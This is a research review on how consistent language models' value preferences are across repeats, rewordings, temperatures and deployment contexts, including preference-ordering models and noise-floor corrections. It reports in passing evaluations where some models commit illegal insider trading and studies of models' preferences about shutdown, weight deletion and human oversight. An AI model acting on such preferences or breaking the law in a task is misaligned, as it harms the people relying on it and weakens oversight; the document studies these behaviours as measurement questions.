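*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures score gaps and flips separately in models that grade other models' answers. The judges scored each answer on its own on a ten-point scale, and also chose the better of two answers in repeated head-to-head comparisons. On average, the two answers' scores differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Questions with almost no difference in score often had high flip rates in the head-to-head comparisons. The study tests judgments of answer quality rather than values, but the link between gaps and flips isn't true by definition, because they come from different tasks.

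Another way to estimate a gap independently is to work it out from comparisons with a third option. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show where this goes wrong. They analyse the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of Thurstone's in which the odds of choosing i over j equal the odds of i over k multiplied by the odds of k over j. Suppose that a respondent prefers i to k 98.01% of the time, and k to j 2% of the time. The inferred preference for i over j is then 50%. If the 98.01% were really 99.99%, the inferred figure would be 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

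An ordinary survey can't tell those two rates apart. If the true rate is 98%, ten runs will all give the same answer about 82% of the time. A tester can therefore measure the gap between two options fairly well when it is small, but will learn only that the gap is large when the choice is lopsided.

An older study offers indirect evidence from questions about values. Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write more than 8,000 questions, including translations, on over 300 topics. They then measured how far a model's answers varied in four situations:

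- across paraphrases of one question;
- across different questions on one topic;
- between multiple-choice and open-ended versions;
- across English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

The models tested, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are now long out of date. The larger ones were fairly consistent on all four measures, though most were somewhat less so in open-ended answers. Their inconsistency also varied by topic, which is more useful for the noise view. On a scale where a complete reversal scores about 0.46, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 across questions on euthanasia and 0 across questions on women's rights. It was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while for GPT-4o the difference was only about 17%.

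We would expect that pattern if controversial topics are the ones where a model's leanings are nearly balanced. But Moore and colleagues didn't measure that balance directly, and different questions on one topic can deserve different answers. A person may think euthanasia morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it. The base version of Llama 3, which hadn't yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant, was more consistent across a topic than the finished version, averaging 0.12 against 0.19 (lower is more consistent). That doesn't necessarily mean it held firmer values, because the measure compares probabilities, and a model that hovered near 50–50 on every question would score as highly consistent without favouring anything.

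### Clinical decisions under rewording

If flips are noise around a value, rewording a case should have little effect on a model's choice, and less than changing what is at stake. The clinical study compares the two. The team took the phrases in each case that bear on a value, such as a patient's wish to avoid surgery, and had GPT-5.2 write paraphrases at five strengths, changing from 20% to 100% of the words. It also wrote versions that reversed the phrase, so that the patient wanted the surgery. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then decided each version ten times.

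When the researchers repeated the original case, 3% of decisions differed from the model's usual one. With paraphrases, the average stayed below 9% at every edit strength, and with reversed values it rose to 23%. The study found that edit strength hardly mattered, but this applies only to the paraphrases and doesn't mean that the models ignored the reversals.

The 23% figure means that most decisions stay the same after a reversal, which may be reasonable. Each case involves at least two values, and a change in the patient's wishes won't alter the decision if a strong concern about harm already outweighed them. In Thurstone's terms, the reversal is a larger push that flips only the cases with a gap smaller than the push. Anyone who thinks a patient's wishes should usually settle the matter will find the same figure worrying, but their objection is to the models' priorities.

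*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* reports a main experiment in which twelve models answered each case ten times. Eleven of them had a median entropy of zero, so on a typical case they gave the same recommendation every time. The models were similarly consistent when the team removed the prompt's instruction to choose, and 99% of replies still recommended one of the two treatments, so that instruction doesn't explain the result.

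In the same experiment, a model's variability had almost no correlation with the disagreement among 25 physicians (−0.005 on average). Cases involving more values didn't produce significantly more variability either. Doctors may disagree because they rank values differently, whereas repeated runs of one model draw on the same ranking. A dilemma that looks finely balanced to people can be an easy choice for a model, so the gap between the options has to be estimated from the model's own answers.

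Stable decisions also don't show which value is behind them. When eight other physicians relabelled which treatment served which value, and the decisions were left unchanged, the highest-weighted value stayed the same for only six of the twelve models, and the full order of the four values for only two. A new version of a model also may not keep the old one's priorities. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team tested in July 2026, gave near-unanimous answers on 46 of the 50 cases, but its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on six of them, and its weight on autonomy was about twice as high.

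### Resistance to correction as evidence of values

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a bolder conclusion, that a stable value lies at the centre of a model's "swings" and resists correction. The paper infers this from two observations. Models swing, giving different answers to the same subjective question, but they also show "rigidity", returning to particular stances even when told to correct them. The reasoning has some appeal, because firmness means resistance to pressure. If a model kept returning to one side of a moral question despite instructions to the contrary, that would be good evidence of a wide gap.

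The experiment that introduces rigidity doesn't test this. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict which emoji went with a tweet, answering each item five times at a temperature of 0.2. On more than half of the items, the five answers weren't all the same. Zhang and colleagues then calculated

gap = consistency − accuracy,

where consistency is the share of the five answers that match the most frequent one, and accuracy is the share that are correct. The average was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3. But all five runs used an identical prompt, and nobody tried to correct the models between them. What the measure detects is repeated error. A model that always gave the same wrong answer to a sum would score 1, the maximum, and a model with firm values that always matched the answer key would score 0.

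Later in the paper, Zhang and colleagues tried to shift ten values, such as tradition and the pursuit of pleasure, in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, and mostly succeeded. They counted a shift as effective if it was comparable to typical differences between national populations. In their validation test, prompting alone produced an effective shift in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and value. The exceptions were tradition in both models and security in Llama. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the core of a model's values is largely unaffected by anything short of retraining.

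Their survey is better evidence of a stable centre. They put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models in 625 imagined situations, which varied economic pressure, social norms, risk and social rank. Eleven of the 21 models they report in detail had less varied value profiles than the people of any country in the survey. But a country contains many people with different values, so a closer comparison would be one person answering in all 625 situations. The scoring also averages a model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, which removes the random variation that remains in a person's single answer.

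A model can resist correction for reasons other than its values. Rupprecht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B has a habit of choosing the last option, which is very rigid but isn't a value. A small model may also fail to follow a correction because it misunderstands the correction. To support the inference from resistance to values, a tester would have to show that the model resists corrections on questions of value, across different wordings and orders, while accepting equally clear corrections elsewhere.

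### One ordering or several

The view that flips are noise requires a model to have a single underlying ordering of values. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, found something close to a single ordering when they gave models 1,079 moral dilemmas with six possible actions each. Nearly every model chose actions based on care and fairness most often, and those based on loyalty and sanctity least. But the preferences shifted with the number of options. GPT-4o seldom chose the action based on sanctity from a list, yet agreed to it fairly often when it was the only option. Llama-3-70b often chose the action based on authority from a list, but rejected it when it was presented alone.

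GPT-4o's answers are compatible with a fixed ordering, since an action can be acceptable without being the best of six. Llama's answers are harder to reconcile with one. If Llama ranks doing nothing above the authority-based action, it should also reject every action it ranks below the authority-based one when asked about each separately.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out stricter conditions that a model's choices must meet before we can infer utilities from them. One, which comes from the standard choice model, is that adding a third option must not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the other two. If a model chooses care three times as often as loyalty, it should still do so when fairness is added as an option. Another is continuity. If an option gradually improves from worse than a rival to better, the probability of choosing it should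 pass through 50%. For GPT-4o's car, that should happen somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000.

In September 2026, Chawla, Thompson and Young published the most direct challenge to this view, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They studied cycles in repeated choices by seven models on four tasks. If choices come from a single ordering plus noise, a majority for A over B means that A has the higher utility, so if B also beats C, A must beat C. More noise brings all the majorities closer to 50%, but it can't turn them into a cycle. Chawla and colleagues found inconsistencies that no single ordering could explain, whatever rule converted utility gaps into probabilities.

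A mixture of rankings can produce such a cycle even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings at random, each a third of the time: A, B, C; or B, C, A; or C, A, B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in two-thirds of runs. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of this kind, with added noise, and it often predicted the models' choices better than a single set of utilities did.

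A mixture of orderings is compatible with the very low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because orderings that differ on close options may still all rank a kayak above an asteroid. Minority answers are errors if the model has a single ordering, but in a mixture they may accurately express another one. If a persona or a task reliably brings out that other ordering, the change of answer isn't random.

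## The view that a model's values belong to its context

A third group of researchers thinks a language model has an orderly set of preferences in each setting. On this view, if a task reliably changes which option a model favours, the change is informative. Similarly, a magistrate may forgive her son for something she would fine a stranger for, and we learn more about her by describing both standards than by averaging them.

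The way models are trained gives some reason to expect their values to depend on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) points out that models learn from sources written by people with very different values, and that there is evidence that an assistant's later training changes its style more than it changes what the model learned earlier. If the paper is right, a tester who swaps a synonym or moves a comma is still testing the model in the same context. Stable answers then show that one set of preferences is orderly, but not that the model has only one set. The robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues had this limit, because even the software extracts placed before the questions gave the model no task to do.

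### The same choice inside five tasks

Trhlik and colleagues varied the deployment context, the larger task within which a model makes a choice. They stated the task in one line at the start of the prompt and added another line after the two options, instructing the model to reason within that task. The tasks were writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post and a video blog script. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. The model could write up to 768 tokens before naming its choice, and it was always instructed not to declare a tie or refuse.

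The team put more than 1.2 million such choices to Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first of two experiments, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or a more interesting culture, and the other two, democracy and life expectancy, were closer to fact. Each model judged all 105 pairs of countries 20 times, in both orders, in every context.

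For each model, trait and pair of contexts, the team then tested whether the choices differed by more than chance. Of these 300 tests, 37% were significant at the 5% level (40% for matters of taste and 31% for the other two traits). To compare this with trivial changes, the team reran Llama-3.3-70B with a paraphrase of the two context lines, and again at five other temperatures:

| Change to Llama-3.3-70B | Significant tests | Average move of a country in the ranking |
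|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) | 1.03 places (matters of taste only) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0.36 places |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) | 0.20 to 0.54 places |

At this threshold, about 5% of tests come out significant even when nothing has changed, so the temperature result is what chance would give. Three or more significant results out of 30 would also turn up by chance about one time in five. The context result is far beyond chance. However, the team tried only one paraphrase, a mild one with wording such as "producing" a news article. It doesn't represent every rewording, and certainly not the company names that moved Llama's rate of illegal trading by 45 points.

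The direction of the shifts is the best evidence that they are orderly. Trhlik and colleagues took the average rank of the eight countries in the Global South and subtracted the average rank of the seven in the Global North, so a larger gap means that a model favours the North. On matters of taste, all five models leaned further South than their own average when writing a video script, and further North when answering the bare question. Llama-3.3-70B's gap was 2.68 places for the bare question and 0.67 for the video script. With paraphrased wording, the gaps were 2.41 and 1.00. On democracy and life expectancy, its gap was 7.5 places, the largest possible, in every context. Random noise wouldn't shift models from four companies in the same direction, or produce the same pattern again when the wording changed.

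### Lives, money and machines

The second experiment used 50 outcomes based on the list that Mazeika and colleagues compiled. The outcomes included sums of money, debts, deaths averted in seven world regions, animals saved, powers gained by AI systems, and world events such as nuclear war. In each context, each model compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order. The team fitted the Thurstone model separately to the answers from each context.

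The broad ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Even so, on average, 60.8% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Each outcome was compared across ten pairs of contexts, and 21.9% of these comparisons showed a significant change. That share was 34% for animals and 24% for human lives, but only 7% for world events.

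Some swaps between neighbours depended closely on the task, although the noise view also predicts such swaps. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above averting one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, the ratios of one outcome's utility to another's. If averting a death has a utility of 3 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 1.5, the rate is 2. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the largest rate across the five contexts by the smallest. The median of these quotients, averaged over the five models, was 2.47.

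This figure may overstate the effect of context, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if context has no effect. The natural comparison would be five repeats of a single context. The rates also depend on where zero is set. The team fixed the utility of "no change" at zero, so an outcome valued only slightly above no change has a utility near zero, and a tiny shift in it can double or halve its exchange rate with everything else. Mistral Small 4 ranked "no change" much lower when writing a Reddit post, which alone would alter all its rates. Measuring every outcome against a million dollars avoids dividing by tiny utilities but doesn't stop zero from shifting. This method still gave an average factor of 1.92, so the exchange rates do seem to depend on the task, though somewhat less than the first figure suggests.

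### Capability and sensitivity

Trhlik and colleagues report that sensitivity to context appears to rise with capability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model they tested, was the most sensitive in both experiments, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was the least. If that pattern holds, better models won't outgrow the problem. Three measures from the second experiment give a more mixed picture:

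| Model | Significant changes of rank | Average move, out of 50 places | Median factor for exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0% | 2.7 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4% | 1.5 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 3.0 | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 17.6% | 2.9 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.0% | 2.6 | 3.68 |

Claude's outcomes moved about as far as those of the smallest Llama, but nearly three times as many of its shifts were statistically significant. A significance test can detect a smaller shift when a model's repeated answers are steadier, so the number of significant results partly measures how steady the model is. The team saw this effect again when it reran the country experiment on Llama-3.3-70B without letting the model reason first. The model's answers became more consistent, and the number of significant tests rose from 22 to 41 out of 60, even though the shift in its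 North–South gap between the neutral prompt and the video script fell from 2.0 places to 1.0.

The exchange rates are better evidence that Claude is more sensitive, because they measure the size of a change. But they depend on the fitted gap between two utilities, which is unreliable when one option is chosen much more often than the other.

Reasoning also accounts for much of the effect on exchange rates. Without it, Qwen3-30B's median factor fell from 2.33 to 1.36. The paper compares 1.36 with 2.47, but 2.47 is the average for all five models. A model that has just written several paragraphs of reasoning in the style of a forum post then makes the choice that follows from that reasoning. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the effect of context rather than creating it, which fits the smaller shifts that remained without reasoning.

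### Why a neutral prompt is also a context

Trhlik and colleagues argue that the neutral prompt is one more context, against the view that it shows a model's real preferences while the other four show how the task changes them. Their evidence comes partly from the text that the models wrote before choosing. With the neutral prompt, the models wrote formally, hedged more than in any other context and usually gave their verdict in the last third of the text. In news articles, they gave it around the midpoint.

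On matters of taste, the neutral prompt put models near the northern end of their range, not at its midpoint. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini had used bare questions and concluded that the model had a built-in bias towards rich Western countries. Three of the five newer models leaned South overall on matters of taste, and an auditor who used only the neutral prompt would have overstated how far any of them leaned North. In the second experiment, the neutral ranking was somewhat unusual, but no more so than the ranking for Reddit posts. It differed from the other rankings by an average of 2.7 places, compared with 3.0 for Reddit posts and about 2.3 for each of the remaining tasks.

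The five contexts need not carry equal weight. Many people ask chatbots bare questions, and for them the neutral result is the relevant one. The neutral prompt is also the only one of the five that doesn't have the model write something for someone else to publish. But it can't serve as a baseline free of any setting, because every prompt gives some indication of what sort of text should follow.

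### Several orderings in one model

In the experiments on deployment context, the tester chooses the setting. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may also switch between orderings when the prompt stays the same. They asked models to pick the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should kill, the larger of two American cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. The runaway car task came from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment in which the public made the same kind of choice.

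Their test for a single ordering is stricter than looking for cycles. If a model chooses A over B in 70% of runs and B over C in 60%, it should choose A over C in at least 70%. The team measured the average shortfall from this rule over all sets of three items and compared it with the shortfall in data simulated from a single ordering. Almost every combination of model and task had a larger shortfall than the simulations. This held when the team analysed each wording and each order of the options separately, so a mixture of prompts can't explain the difference.

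Some of the violations were complete cycles, which no single ordering can produce. For example, GPT-OSS-20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But a shortfall can arise without a cycle if some items are noisier than others, which the version of the Thurstone model used by Mazeika and colleagues allows. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C. The model would choose A over B in 92% of runs and B over C in 57%, but A over C in only 69%, which breaks the rule by 23 points even though the ordering never changes. The test therefore rules out a single ordering with the same noise for every item, but a single ordering with uneven noise could still explain the violations that aren't cycles.

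To model several orderings, Chawla and colleagues give item i a score θ_ik in ordering k. The model first picks an ordering, with probability π_k, and then chooses i over j with probability

p_ij(k) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(θ_jk − θ_ik)).

The second term is the Bradley–Terry model, and α_k is the share of choices the language model makes at random, with each option equally likely. The overall probability of choosing i is the sum of π_k p_ij(k) over all orderings.

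Suppose a model uses one ordering in 70% of runs and another in 30%, and makes a tenth of its choices by coin flip. The first ordering puts A two points above B, and the second reverses that gap. The model will choose A in 84% of runs under the first ordering and 16% under the second, or 64% overall. A tester who assumed a single ordering would conclude that the model mildly prefers A, when it has two fairly strong and opposite preferences.

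The team allowed up to five orderings and used their weights to calculate an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight. On the moral dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.57 for the human data. One human ordering, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women. Another, at 26%, protected doctors, executives and people obeying the law. Gemma 4's single ordering resembled the first. DeepSeek's figure is close to the maximum of five, and in the team's tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

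To check the fit, Chawla and colleagues hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden choices, repeating this for each fifth. The mixture did as well as or better than a single ordering in most cases. Its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. This is decent evidence that the extra orderings capture something real, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 had a larger shortfall on the moral dilemmas than GPT-OSS-20B even though the method gave Gemma 4 only one ordering.

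Several orderings don't always mean several values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also had about three orderings for city populations, a question with one correct ranking. Two of them, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third among the 50 cities, and the dominant one put it 41st. The paper's term for this is structured confusion. Some of the moral orderings could be confusion too. The team acknowledges that it hasn't validated them independently, for instance by checking whether the models' written reasoning differs from one ordering to another.

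These orderings appear within a fixed prompt, so they differ from the preferences that Trhlik's team found across tasks. The two would be connected if changing the task changed the weights π_k. Writing a video script would then give more weight to an ordering that the model already uses occasionally when it answers a bare question. A tester could fit the orderings to the neutral answers and check whether the same orderings, with new weights, predict the choices in scripts. If they didn't, the task would be creating preferences instead of reweighting existing ones.

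### How finely to divide contexts

If every wording counts as a context, every flip expresses a different value, and no result could count against the contextual view. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, shows that this is a real difficulty. He kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the format of the question. The 15 outcomes concerned the models' own treatment, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight.

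In two formats, the model either chose between pairs of outcomes or predicted its choice. In two others, it collected points while a penalty, described in numbers or in words, rose step by step, and the score was the penalty level at which it stopped. In the fifth, it stated an exchange rate directly. The outcome rankings from the two choice formats had a correlation of 0.99, and those from the two penalty formats had a correlation of 0.86. The rankings from direct choices had correlations of 0.01 and −0.29 with those from the two penalty formats.

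Hung then examined the differences between the models' preferences, and found that 87.6% of that variation depended on the format. In simulated data with no effect of format, the average was 27.8%. The 87.6% figure excludes preferences that all the models share, and it covers only five of the eight models because the other three gave too many unusable answers. Preferences about human oversight were the most stable across formats. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights, no stable difference between models remained.

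It is simpler to suppose that the formats measure different things than that each brings out its own orderly preferences. Someone may prefer one outcome to another without being willing to give up much to secure it. A setting should count as a context with its own values only if its preferences survive rewording and differ from those in other settings in a way that also survives rewording. The shift towards the South in video scripts meets both conditions, at least for Llama-3.3-70B and one paraphrase.

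### Adapting to an audience

A model that favours different countries in a video script and a news article may simply be writing what suits each audience, as a speechwriter can work for both parties without changing her politics. Its one steady value would then be to do the task well, and its choice of country would be weak evidence of any preference of its own.

The design makes this objection hard to dismiss. Trhlik and colleagues distinguish a deployment context from explicit role-play because it doesn't tell the model to be someone else. But they also say that the video script requires the model to speak as the user who will deliver it, and all five models moved towards the South in that context. Many of the 50 outcomes are also addressed to "you", as in "You owe someone $100." In a Reddit post, "you" could easily mean the imagined poster, which might be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked debts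 higher there.

Trhlik and colleagues concede that they haven't separated a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers about the user's expectations. They add that their claims about context hold whatever the cause. That is right for a newspaper that uses a model to draft articles, since a slanted article has the same effect on its readers either way. But the cause matters for judging how firmly the model holds its values. If the model is adapting to what it thinks the user expects, its preference between countries is weak and its tendency to please is strong.

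Two further experiments could help to show whether a model is only suiting its audience or has a settled preference in that setting. A tester could state in the prompt that the blog's viewers favour the North, which should move the model's choice North only if it is suiting its audience. The tester could also have the model choose before it learns what it will be writing, then check whether it keeps to that choice in the script.

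## Whether rewording changes answers more than repetition does

The three views disagree about what a changed answer means, but some changes are due to chance alone. A model that picks A in 70% of runs will often answer A to one wording and B to the next, even if the rewording has no effect on that rate. To interpret a changed answer, a tester first has to know the noise floor, which is how often the answer changes when the same prompt is repeated.

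### How temperature sets the noise floor

Every candidate token has a raw score, called a logit, from which the software calculates its probability. If A's logit exceeds B's by a gap g, the probability of A at temperature T is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

With a gap of 1, this gives:

| Temperature | Model answers A | Two identical prompts get different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 21% |
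| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |

The model leans towards A by the same amount in every row, so a raw flip rate means little unless the tester also states the temperature.

Testing at a low temperature removes most of the noise, but it also magnifies the effect of wording on close choices. Suppose a rewording shifts a logit gap of 0.2 from favouring A to favouring B. At temperature 1, A's share falls from 55% to 45%. At temperature 0.2 it falls from 73% to 27%, and at temperature 0 from 100% to 0%, although the logits move by the same small amount each time. Didenko and colleagues cite a related warning from Miller that lowering the temperature may only move variation from the repeats, where averaging can remove it, to the differences between questions, where it can't.

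### Temperature in the insider-trading test

Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Low Temperature Evaluations*, kept the insider-trading prompt fixed and varied only the temperature. The team ran seven models 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, according to a later paper from the same foundation, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026).

At every temperature, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to trade. Mistral Small 3.2 broke the law in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often at higher temperatures. Qwen3-235B broke it in 1.7% of runs at temperature zero and about 30% at 0.7 and above. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate rose from 5.3% at zero to 53.3% at 0.6, then fell at higher temperatures.

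Qwen's leaning may not have changed at all, despite the large rise in its trading rate. A fixed gap of 0.6 against trading would produce rates of 23% at temperature 0.5 and 30% at 0.7, and the observed rates were about 25% and 30%. DeepSeek's figures don't fit the formula, under which a rate below 50% rises towards 50% as temperature increases but never passes it. The formula covers a choice made in a single draw, but a reply in this scenario runs to many tokens, so temperature can also change the text that leads up to the choice.

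Henselmans and Prinzhorn found run-to-run variability of 3% to 10% even at temperature zero. Mistral's rate never exceeded 76%, so the model can't have given the same answer in all 300 runs at that temperature.

### Correcting for chance

Let p be the probability of A under the original wording and q the probability under the new one. One run of each will disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

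Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the rewording with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the disagreement between the wordings leaves

p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)².

For the earlier example, with rates of 80% and 60%, the raw disagreement is 44%. The original disagrees with itself 32% of the time and the rewording 48%, for an average of 40%, so the excess is 4 points. Most of the raw figure is chance. But 4 points also makes the rewording sound feebler than it was, and it is better to take the square root, which recovers the 20-point difference in rates. (With more than two possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences in probability.)

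The correction has to account for the noise in both wordings, because subtracting the self-disagreement of only one makes the result depend on which wording the tester starts from. For the same pair of prompts, starting from the original gives 44 − 32 = 12 points, while starting from the other wording gives 44 − 48 = −4 points.

The result is different when the tester compares each answer with a reference answer, here the usual answer, A. After the rewording, 40% of answers differ from A, compared with 20% when the tester repeats the original prompt, an excess of 20 points. The same rewording can therefore yield an excess of 4 or 20 points, depending on whether the tester compares single runs with each other or with the usual answer.

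### Small effects on average

In several studies of value questions, rewording has changed answers little more than repetition does. For the clinical cases in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, the flip rates for paraphrases and repeats did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). This is weak evidence that the rates are equal, since the test may have missed a real difference. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts on everyday moral dilemmas, while models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% when given the same question again.

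*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a similar check on 262 prompts, each of which the models answered four times after rewording. One prompt compares an unframed watercolour with a spaniel in a waterproof coat, both caught in the rain. The paper reports that the results were robust to these rewrites and sensibly limits the claim to them.

Didenko and colleagues had much less noise in their results because they ran GYROval at temperature zero. They put each item to each model 30 or 50 times, and the median model gave its usual answer in about 99.5% of runs. To measure the remaining noise, they randomly split the runs from one condition in half and compared the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median difference between the halves was 0.000 and the largest was 0.0013. Switching from English to Russian moved scores by an average of 0.029 on the axis from obedience to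 emancipation and 0.036 on the axis from sacred to secular values.

Those shifts are far larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the choice of scenarios also introduces chance variation. When the team treated every reply as a separate observation, 11 of 22 comparisons between the languages were significant after correction for multiple tests, but none was significant when they treated each scenario as one observation. The language did change the answers to these scenarios, but a different set might not show the same shift.

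The team also used random splits to find a ceiling for how well two rankings of the models could agree. If two halves of the same data agreed only moderately, nobody should expect better agreement between two languages. For theme and role, different scenarios belong to each group, so the team shuffled scenarios between groups to find the ceiling. The table gives the average correlation between rankings, with the ceiling in brackets:

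| What changed | Obedience–emancipation | Sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.966 (1.000) | 0.989 (1.000) |
| Language | 0.901 (1.000) | 0.791 (1.000) |
| Theme of the scenario | 0.592 (0.685) | 0.413 (0.436) |
| Model's role, such as adviser or agent | 0.653 (0.798) | 0.347 (0.559) |

The correlation of 0.413 between themes is close to the ceiling, the score that perfectly stable rankings would have reached, so it shows little instability even though it is low. The low figure for role on the same axis reflects a real loss of stability.

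Temperature had no significant effect on any model's GYROval score. Averaging could explain why this seems to contradict the results for DeepSeek and Qwen, since each score is an average over about 112 scenarios. A higher temperature moves the answers to every scenario towards an even split, so changes in scenarios where a model favours one option can offset changes where it favours the other. The insider-trading test has only one scenario, so its changes can't cancel out this way. GYROval has only one version of each question in each language, so it can't be used to compare the effect of ordinary rewording with that of repetition.

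### Steady repeats and unsteady paraphrases

Agreement between repeats doesn't guarantee agreement between wordings. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, tested four small models on a 40-item questionnaire about values and on 1,613 dilemmas with two possible actions. They repeated each question ten times and counted the share on which the answer changed at least once. They then added four options to the dilemmas, such as staying neutral or declining to take a stance:

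| Model | Questionnaire | Dilemmas, two options | Dilemmas, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 24.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 18.7% |

This measure makes models look more erratic than they are. A model that departs from its usual answer in only 14% of runs will do so at least once in ten runs on 78% of questions. GLM's results also show that the noise floor depends on both the model and the question format, since its answers to the dilemmas went from perfectly repeatable to mostly unrepeatable when it had more options.

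Mistral never changed its answer when an identical questionnaire item was repeated, but it kept only 20.51% of its answers after small changes to the prompt. Random answers on the six-point scale would match about 17% of the time. Random variation between repetitions can't explain the drop. However, the measure ignores the size of a change, so a move from 4 to 5 counts the same as a move from 1 to 6. Three undergraduates who answered both the original and the paraphrased questionnaire gave consistent answers 95% of the time.

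The opposite problem arises when a model's answers vary so much on repetition that they hide the effect of wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested models that grade texts rather than choose between values, but its design separates the effects of rewording and repetition well. Each of 25 models judged 880 items, twice under one instruction and twice under a rewording of it. When the models rated summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, their agreement was on average 18.1 points lower across wordings than across repeats. On three tasks with only two possible verdicts, the gap was between 3.4 and 5.7 points.

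On the coherence task, Llama 3 8B agreed with itself on every repeat and on 66.8% of rewordings. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on 63.0% of repeats and 62.8% of rewordings. DeepSeek's verdicts were less consistent across wordings than Llama's, even though subtracting one rate from the other suggests that wording affected Llama badly and DeepSeek hardly at all. This can happen because noise makes repeats disagree more and also shrinks the extra disagreement that rewording causes. In the temperature formula, the small push described earlier, from 0.2 in favour of A to 0.2 in favour of B, adds 21 points of disagreement at temperature 0.2 but only 1 point at temperature 1.

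Bellibatlu and colleagues respond by excluding any result where a model agrees with itself on less than 90% of repeats. They acknowledge that this rule favours their headline result, because including the noisy results reduces the effect on the coherence task from 18.1 to 15.8 points. Of the 87 results they kept, 36 showed an effect smaller than the test could reliably detect. They call these 36 uninformative, which is more accurate than treating them as evidence that the models are stable.

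### Large effects in single scenarios

The largest effects of wording come from tests in which a model acts as an agent. In *Minor Wording Changes*, the rates varied much less across six repeated sets of 300 runs than across the 36 rewordings. Libert and colleagues found equally large effects in newer models. They wrote three scenarios, about a chemical leak, a sale to a confused elderly customer and a question about a financial firm's data policy. They gave each scenario five levels of stakes and five complete paraphrases, and ran each combination 100 times at temperature 0.7.

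Each model's largest gap between paraphrases at a single level of stakes ranged from 46 points for Mistral Large to 99 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 97. With 100 runs per paraphrase, chance alone would typically produce a gap of at most 12 points among five paraphrases, and the largest of a model's fifteen such gaps would be around 20 points.

A near-tie also doesn't easily explain a 99-point gap. At temperature 0.7, moving a rate from 1% to 99% takes a change of about 6.4 in the logit gap, 16 times the small push in the earlier example. That calculation assumes a single draw, and a model that reasons first might turn a small initial difference into a large one. The paraphrases were also complete rewrites, so they may have changed the emphasis unintentionally. Still, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade under all 36 wordings of the insider-trading scenario, while a later model in the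 same series almost completely reversed its choice when another scenario was reworded, so stability under rewording in one dilemma is poor evidence of stability in another.

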